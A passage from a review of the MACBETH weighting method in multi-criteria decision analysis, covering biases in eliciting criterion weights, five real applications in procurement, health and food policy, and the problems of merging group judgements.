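Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by insufficient adjustment, meaning that people stop adjusting a value before they reach the right answer. Suppose our tenant starts at the neutral rent of 1,200 euros and lowers it until a flat with a long commute is as good as one with a short commute. The right answer is 955 euros, but the tenant stops at 975, which makes the commute seem worth 75 per cent of the rent improvement instead of 82. Now suppose the tenant shortens a 45-minute commute until the time saved is worth as much as a quiet street. The right answer is just under 37 minutes, but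 the tenant stops at 38, which makes a good commute seem worth 3.6 times as much as quiet instead of 3 times. The same mistake therefore lowers the weight of commute when the tenant adjusts the rent and raises it when the tenant adjusts the commute.

This fits the results well, but the experiment varied the criterion used for comparison, not the level from which people started. A direct test would start some people at the worst level and others at the best. *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* reports an experiment closer to this, with 320 subjects, in which the analyst's starting point shifted the value functions. Trade-off weights also depend on these functions.

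Sun and colleagues recommend combining comparisons with both the most and the least valued criterion. This gave the middle criterion an average weight of 29.9 per cent, between the other two results. Combining two sets of answers will usually give a result between them, so this does not prove that the combined weights are more accurate, though they plausibly are if the two sets have opposite errors.

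In MACBETH, the tenant never adjusts a level, so this kind of error can't arise in the weighting questions. A full matrix also compares each swing profile with both the most attractive one and the neutral one, so it doesn't depend on a single reference point. An early answer could still influence later ones. A tenant who has just called the cut in rent "extreme" may judge everything else by that standard, and another who began with the quiet street might use the words differently. An experimenter could test for this by changing the order of the questions, but none of these studies did so with MACBETH.

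### Combining methods and explaining them

Combining direct judgements with comparisons may work better than using either alone. Corrente, Greco and Rezaei (2024), in *Better decisions with less cognitive load*, had students rate a set of options and then compare only a few of them using the best-worst method. The combination represented the students' preferences significantly better than best-worst comparisons alone. The experiment did not test criterion weights, but an analyst could try the same approach there by asking for a few swing points and checking them with verbal comparisons.

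Pöyhönen also recommends combining methods and letting people review the results as they go. In one experiment, teaching people how the method worked seemed to reduce both the splitting effect and the neglect of ranges, but the groups were too small for a firm conclusion. If the finding holds up, experiments in which students answer a questionnaire alone may overstate the biases that occur with a good facilitator, for MACBETH as much as for the other methods. Published applications rarely report such biases, but Pöyhönen points out that analysts don't usually check for them.

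## Weights derived with MACBETH in reported decisions

Ministries, hospitals and expert panels have used MACBETH on their own problems, whereas the participants in most weighting experiments had little at stake. Reports on these applications show whether a group can complete the procedure and how much the weights then affect the choice. Only the first of the five cases below led to a documented decision.

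| Application | Who judged | Criteria | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicles, Portugal | Tender commission | 4, with more detailed ones below | Contract for 260 vehicles |
| Dialysis machines, Spain | Hospital managers | 5 | Recommended maintenance policy |
| Colorectal cancer drugs, England | 13 clinicians, researchers and patient representatives | 9 | Simulated appraisal |
| Lymphoma drugs, China | 28 specialists | 9 | Proposed framework |
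| Beef and pulses, Denmark and Portugal | 8 researchers | 14 | Research model |

### Choices that hardly depended on the exact weights

In the Portuguese tender, the commission weighted its four main criteria before any company had bid. It started from weights calculated by M-MACBETH and adjusted them within the ranges its own judgements allowed. The commission weighted the more detailed criteria in separate matrices, one for each branch of the hierarchy, which kept each matrix fairly small.

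Three companies reached the negotiations, but the final offer of one broke the formal rules. Bana e Costa and Simões Marques report that Steyr's Pandur II beat Mowag's Piranha by about 10 points. The Piranha was better only on technical requirements. With the other three weights kept in proportion, it would have won only if that criterion's weight had been above 57.5 per cent. The commission had ranked costs above technical requirements, so the weight of technical requirements had to be below 50 per cent, and this ranking was enough to settle the award.

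The commission also kept some freedom after publishing the weights in advance. It used further verbal judgements to score costs and the technical criteria after opening the bids. A generous score can help a bidder as much as a favourable weight can. The published neutral and good levels reduced this freedom.

The model of replacing beef with pulses depended even less on its weights. Pires and colleagues publish all 14 weights, and each is a whole number divided by 248, so the basic scores can be worked out. The last column below shows the weights that the rank sum formula would give from the experts' ranking alone.

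| Criterion | Basic score | Weight | Rank sum weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 31 | 12.5% | 13.3% |
| Diet-related health | 30 | 12.1% | 12.4% |
| Biodiversity | 28 | 11.3% | 11.4% |
| Water use | 26 | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Affordability | 24 | 9.7% | 9.5% |
| Pollution | 21 | 8.5% | 8.6% |
| Environment-related health | 19 | 7.7% | 7.6% |
| Land use | 17 | 6.9% | 6.7% |
| Profitability | 15 | 6.0% | 5.7% |
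| Public acceptance | 13 | 5.2% | 4.8% |
| Local economic development | 10 | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| Fair and ethical practices | 7 | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| Accessibility | 5 | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| Impact on local communities | 2 | 0.8% | 1.0% |

The two sets of weights never differ by as much as one percentage point, so the verbal comparisons added almost nothing to the ranking. The even spacing may reflect the experts' actual preferences, but people who simply work down a list one step at a time would produce the same pattern. The linear programme would also produce it if the experts judged most neighbouring swings to be only slightly different, because it keeps the gaps as small as the answers allow.

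Equal weights would have ranked the five diets in the same order in both countries, with complete replacement of beef first. In Portugal, complete replacement scores at least as well as 75 per cent replacement on every criterion, so no set of weights could rank 75 per cent replacement higher.

Pires and colleagues conclude from their sensitivity analysis that no change in the weights would alter the recommendation. Their own scores suggest an exception. If public acceptance had a weight of about 25 per cent instead of 5, and the other weights shrank in proportion, complete replacement would lose its lead to the present diet or to replacing only a quarter of the beef. The experts had no population surveys on acceptance and estimated it themselves. (The published total for complete replacement in Denmark, 97.9, also seems to be a slip, since the scores and weights give 91.9. The order stays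 the same.)

### Choices that turned on the weights

Managers at a public hospital in Ciudad Real, Spain, compared three ways of maintaining dialysis machines. The hospital could have a technician present on every shift, as it already did, or call in the official repair service and keep either one or two machines in reserve. The option with two reserve machines ranked first for all four groups of patients.

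Assuming that value is linear in maintenance costs, one can work out most of the weights from the overall scores that Carnero and Gómez publish.

| Criterion | Neutral level | Good level | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of care | Machines available 99.71 to 99.80% of the time | Over 99.90% | 38% |
| Care cover | Little room for extra patients | Up to double the normal capacity, and more out of hours | 29% |
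| Maintenance costs | 40,000 euros a year | 20,000 euros a year | 14% |
| Financing costs and staff acceptance | 3,600 euros a year; repairs must start at once | Nothing; staff can schedule repairs | 19% together |

For patients with hepatitis B, the reserve machines scored 87 and the existing policy 75. Both policies gave the same quality of care. The existing one had lower financing costs and was more acceptable to staff, but the reserve machines gave better care cover because the hospital could treat more people. The existing policy would have scored higher if care cover had weighed less than about 19 per cent. Carnero and Gómez tested changes in the weights of costs and staff acceptance, but not of care cover.

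These weights can also be checked, because two of the criteria are measured in euros a year. The weights are multiples of 1/21, which suggests basic scores of 8 for quality, 6 for cover, 3 for maintenance costs and a total of 4 for the last two criteria. If those last two scores are also whole numbers, financing costs got at least 1 point for a saving of 3,600 euros, while maintenance costs got 3 points for 20,000. A euro of financing then counted for at least 1.85 times as much as a euro of maintenance. Separate budgets might justify this, but Carnero and Gómez give no such reason. The managers may have paid too little attention to the ranges, as people did in the experiments on ratings of importance.

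The same kind of check gives a more worrying result for the English exercise on colorectal cancer. In *Multiple criteria decision analysis in the context of health technology assessment*, Angelis, Montibeller and colleagues (2017) used MACBETH for both the value scales and the weights. At a one-day meeting in London, 13 people, including oncologists, health economists, a patient and a carer, compared three drug treatments for patients whose first chemotherapy had failed. They began with 18 criteria and kept nine.

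| Criterion | Lower level | Upper level | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall survival | 6.2 months | 14.9 months | 29% |
| Grade 4 (life-threatening) side effects | 10% of patients | None | 23% |
| Quality of life, where 1 is full health | 0.75 | 0.90 | 13% |
| Medical costs other than the drug | £7,086 | None | 12% |
| Dosing | Many hours every two weeks | Up to an hour every two weeks | 7% |
| Chemical novelty | Second or later in its class | First in its class | 6% |
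| Survival without progression | 1.9 months | 7.6 months | 5% |
| Approvals for other diseases | 0 | 3 | 3% |
| Late-stage trials for other diseases | 0 | 21 | 2% |

Value is linear in survival and in side effects between these levels, so each extra month of survival is worth 3.3 points overall, and each percentage point fewer patients with grade 4 side effects is worth 2.3. If median survival is treated as the average, sparing one patient in 100 such a side effect counts for as much as giving all 100 another 0.7 months of life, or 70 months in total. Median survival on these drugs was 10 to 13.5 months.

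The group would probably not have accepted this exchange if someone had put it to them. The participants may have thought more about how terrible a life-threatening side effect is than about how few patients the improvement from 10 per cent to none would help. The facilitator asked them to compare the gaps between the proposed scores, but Angelis and colleagues mention no question about such trade-offs.

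The weight on side effects strongly affected the overall scores. Cetuximab scored 45.7, panitumumab 42.3 and aflibercept with chemotherapy 14.4, although patients on aflibercept survived longest. Some 21 per cent of them had grade 4 side effects, much worse than the lower level of 10 per cent, and this reduced aflibercept's score by 27 points. At 10 per cent, it would have scored about 42, nearly the same as panitumumab.

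That lower level was a late change. The organisers had planned a range from 24 to 10 per cent, but the group decided that the lower level should be satisfactory rather than the worst imaginable, and moved the range to 10 to 0 per cent. If the participants did not adjust their weights to the new range, the change may have determined which treatment came last.

The weights also determined which drug ranked first. Cetuximab's 5.8 points for being the first drug in its chemical class exceeded its lead over panitumumab. Lowering the weight of novelty from 5.8 per cent to less than 2.5, or raising that of dosing from 7 to more than 11.8, would have put panitumumab first. Angelis and colleagues call the ranking fairly robust because changing any one weight by half or less does not reverse it. But half of a small weight is only a few percentage points, and the same verbal answers can easily fit weights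 that differ by that much.

### How a group arrives at one matrix

The English group and the Portuguese commission both worked in decision conferences. In these meetings, the people concerned discuss the problem with a facilitator, who builds the model on a screen as they talk. The participants agree on a word or a range of words for each cell of the matrix.

Discussion lets people use each other's knowledge. Some of the English participants couldn't tell what a difference in quality-of-life scores meant until the clinicians and patients explained it. The group also started with opposing views on the value of extra months of life, and after a long discussion agreed that each month was worth the same. But participants remained evenly split on whether to count approvals and late-stage trials for other diseases, so both criteria stayed in. Without them, cetuximab's lead would have shrunk from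 3.4 points to 1.3. The group also left out grade 3 side effects because it didn't have time to rework the model that day.

A discussion can also give too much influence to whoever leads it. At the Spanish hospital, the head of technical services coordinated the group and acted as its analyst, although that department was responsible for the maintenance under discussion. The hospital used the nominal group technique, in which members put forward their own views before a structured discussion, and this gives quieter members a better chance. When half of the group called one difference "strong" and the other half "very strong", the matrix recorded both words. (This is an odd split for what the article elsewhere calls three decision makers.)

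For the value scales in the beef study, specialists in small groups each answered an online poll alone, then compared their answers and agreed on an entry for each cell. All eight experts weighted the criteria together in one online session.

Sanchez-Lopez and Bana e Costa (2009), in *The MACBETH Approach for Multicriteria Evaluation of Rural Development Projects*, describe a rural development programme in Bolivia that began with separate interviews because each specialist knew only part of the problem. Four specialists, in participation, gender equity, the environment and human rights, each wrote an account of an ideal project, and the others commented on it. This produced 17 criteria, and the process continued through interviews and decision conferences.

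Groups too large or too scattered to meet can use questionnaires. For *A value framework for lymphoma therapies based on MACBETH method*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) sent one to seven physicians, seven pharmacists, seven health economists and seven medical insurance experts across China, and all 28 replied. If they answered every comparison, each person made 45 judgements to weight the nine criteria and another 90 for the value scales. The team then averaged the individual weights.

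| Criterion | Mean weight |
|---|---|
| Quality-adjusted life years | 17.43% |
| Survival without progression | 16.11% |
| Share of patients whose tumours respond | 14.39% |
| Serious side effects | 13.54% |
| Patients stopping because of side effects | 11.83% |
| Annual medical costs | 11.30% |
| Dosage and administration | 7.08% |
| Number of alternative medicines | 4.59% |
| Mortality of the disease | 3.73% |

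He and colleagues do not report how many of the matrices contained contradictions, or how people working through a questionnaire resolved them.

In a Delphi process, people answer separately over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers before each new round. Pires and colleagues recommend it for future versions of their model because it would involve more people than their eight academics. A Delphi process also puts less pressure on participants to agree with a senior colleague than a meeting does, but they can't easily find out why someone else chose a different word.

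### What merging the answers can hide

Voting on each cell of the matrix separately can create a contradiction that no member of the group has made. Suppose three people plan to share a flat and care only about rent, commute and floor area. Each person fills in the matrix alone, and all three sets of answers are consistent.

| Comparison | First person | Second person | Third person | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
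| Rent–commute | very weak | very weak | very weak | very weak |
| Rent–area | moderate | strong | strong | strong |
| Commute–area | weak | weak | weak | weak |
| Commute–neutral | moderate | strong | moderate | moderate |
| Area–neutral | weak | weak | very weak | weak |

No scale can represent all five of the majority's answers, because they form the same contradictory set as in the earlier example of a tenant with three criteria. M-MACBETH would report the contradiction and suggest ways to fix it, but none of the three people has made a mistake. They disagree about whether the lower rent is worth more than the other two improvements together, and they need to discuss that question directly.

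Averaging weights avoids this problem. If everyone uses the same value scales, an option's score under the average weights is also the average of its individual scores, so an option that everyone prefers to another will still beat it. This is no longer true if the group averages the value scales as well. In the next example, one flat costs 1,050 euros but has a long commute, and the other costs 1,200 euros but is 30 minutes from work.

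| | Weight of rent | Value of 1,050 euros | Weight of commute | Value of 30 minutes | Cheaper flat | Closer flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 60% | 70 | 40% | 90 | 42 | 36 |
| Second person | 20% | 50 | 80% | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Averages | 40% | 60 | 60% | 50 | 24 | 30 |

Both people prefer the cheaper flat, but the averaged model recommends the closer one. The second person cares a lot about commuting but sees almost no value in a 30-minute journey, and averaging the weights and values separately loses that connection. The lymphoma framework uses mean weights and a single value function for each criterion. If those functions are also averages, the framework could rank two drugs in the opposite order from all 28 people.

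Averages also depend on who takes part. With seven people from each profession, each profession had a quarter of the influence, and patients had none. All four professions put quality-adjusted life years, progression-free survival and tumour response in their top three, but the insurance experts gave the most weight to progression-free survival, a difference that the averages do not show.

He and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.944 between the people who answered, on a scale where 1 is perfect reliability. This sounds like near-unanimity, but the statistic comes in two forms. One describes how closely individuals agree, and the other how reliable the average of the whole group is, which rises with the size of the group. The article doesn't say which form it uses. If 0.944 is the reliability of an average of 28 people, the standard formula for converting one into the other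 gives

0.944 / (28 − 27 × 0.944) ≈ 0.38

for individuals. He and colleagues themselves regard anything below 0.4 as poor. The average could therefore be stable even if the people behind it disagreed considerably.

### The same person using two methods

None of the five applications above derived the weights a second time by another method. *A career choice problem* (Bana e Costa and Chagas, 2002) came closer by using MACBETH to help one person choose between several careers and comparing the results with those from SMART, which the same person had already used for the same choice.

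Comparing two methods on one person avoids a difficulty of the coffee-shop experiment, where each tool had different users. But the person had already worked through the problem once, so any change in the weights could come from the switch from numbers to words, from having thought longer about the careers, or from a change of mind. The person might also have remembered the first ranking and tried to reproduce it, or tried to correct a disappointing result.

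A single career choice can show how the two procedures differ in use, but not which one gives better weights. Agreement on the winner would not settle this, because a career that was best on every criterion would win with any weights. A proper comparison would need many people, half of them starting with MACBETH, and would have to examine both the weights themselves and choices where they lead to different answers.

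### Feasibility, acceptance and extent of use

The reports show that people can complete a MACBETH weighting outside the laboratory. Officials, managers, clinicians and researchers did so with 4 to 14 criteria, in meetings, online and by questionnaire. The Portuguese tender also shows that the method can work under the legal constraints of public purchasing.

There is less evidence on acceptance. The Spanish managers proposed no changes to their value scales, and the experts in the beef study said that the overall scores matched their expectations and the literature. Such reactions are encouraging, but people may approve a result because it looks plausible or because the meeting is nearly over. None of the five reports includes an anonymous survey of the participants or the number of warnings about contradictions they received. Fernández Barberis and Escribano Ródenas, who applied MACBETH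 to rankings in education, expect academic authorities and students to accept the result because it has a solid justification, but this expectation is based on argument rather than observation.

Repeated use is better evidence that the method is workable. The Portuguese defence ministry chose MACBETH because it had worked in earlier public tenders, and later used it in or prepared it for several other purchases. The ministry is unlikely to have done so if its officials had found the method unworkable. However, they had an expert facilitator, Bana e Costa himself, whereas the MACBETH users in the coffee-shop experiment had only the software, and many of them did not find it easy to use.

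People close to the method wrote much of this literature. Bana e Costa was an author of the reports on the tender, the career choice and the Bolivian programme, and the teams behind the dialysis and beef studies included researchers from the Lisbon centre where he worked. Other researchers produced the Chinese lymphoma study and the English cancer exercise. The developers' involvement is partly a strength, because they know how to run the procedure properly, but they have less reason to publish a case in which a group abandoned the procedure or rejected the weights.

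A completed decision also does not show that its weights were right. The report on the armoured vehicles ends with the signing of the contracts and does not cover how the vehicles or their supplier performed. Even a good outcome would have been weak evidence for the weights, because the same bid would have won with many other weights. Carnero and Gómez planned to monitor the costs, availability and quality of care after the hospital changed its policy. Monitoring could show whether the predicted performance was correct, but not whether extra capacity deserved twice the weight of maintenance costs.

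These reports don't show how many users MACBETH has. Carnero and Gómez cite 13 publications on real-world applications up to 2016, and the method has spread from Portugal to at least Spain, Brazil, Bolivia, England and China. Its prominent uses include health, public purchasing and development projects. Most studies of maintenance policies use the Analytic Hierarchy Process instead. Published cases probably miss much of the work that consultants do for companies and ministries, since they have no reason to publish it in a journal.
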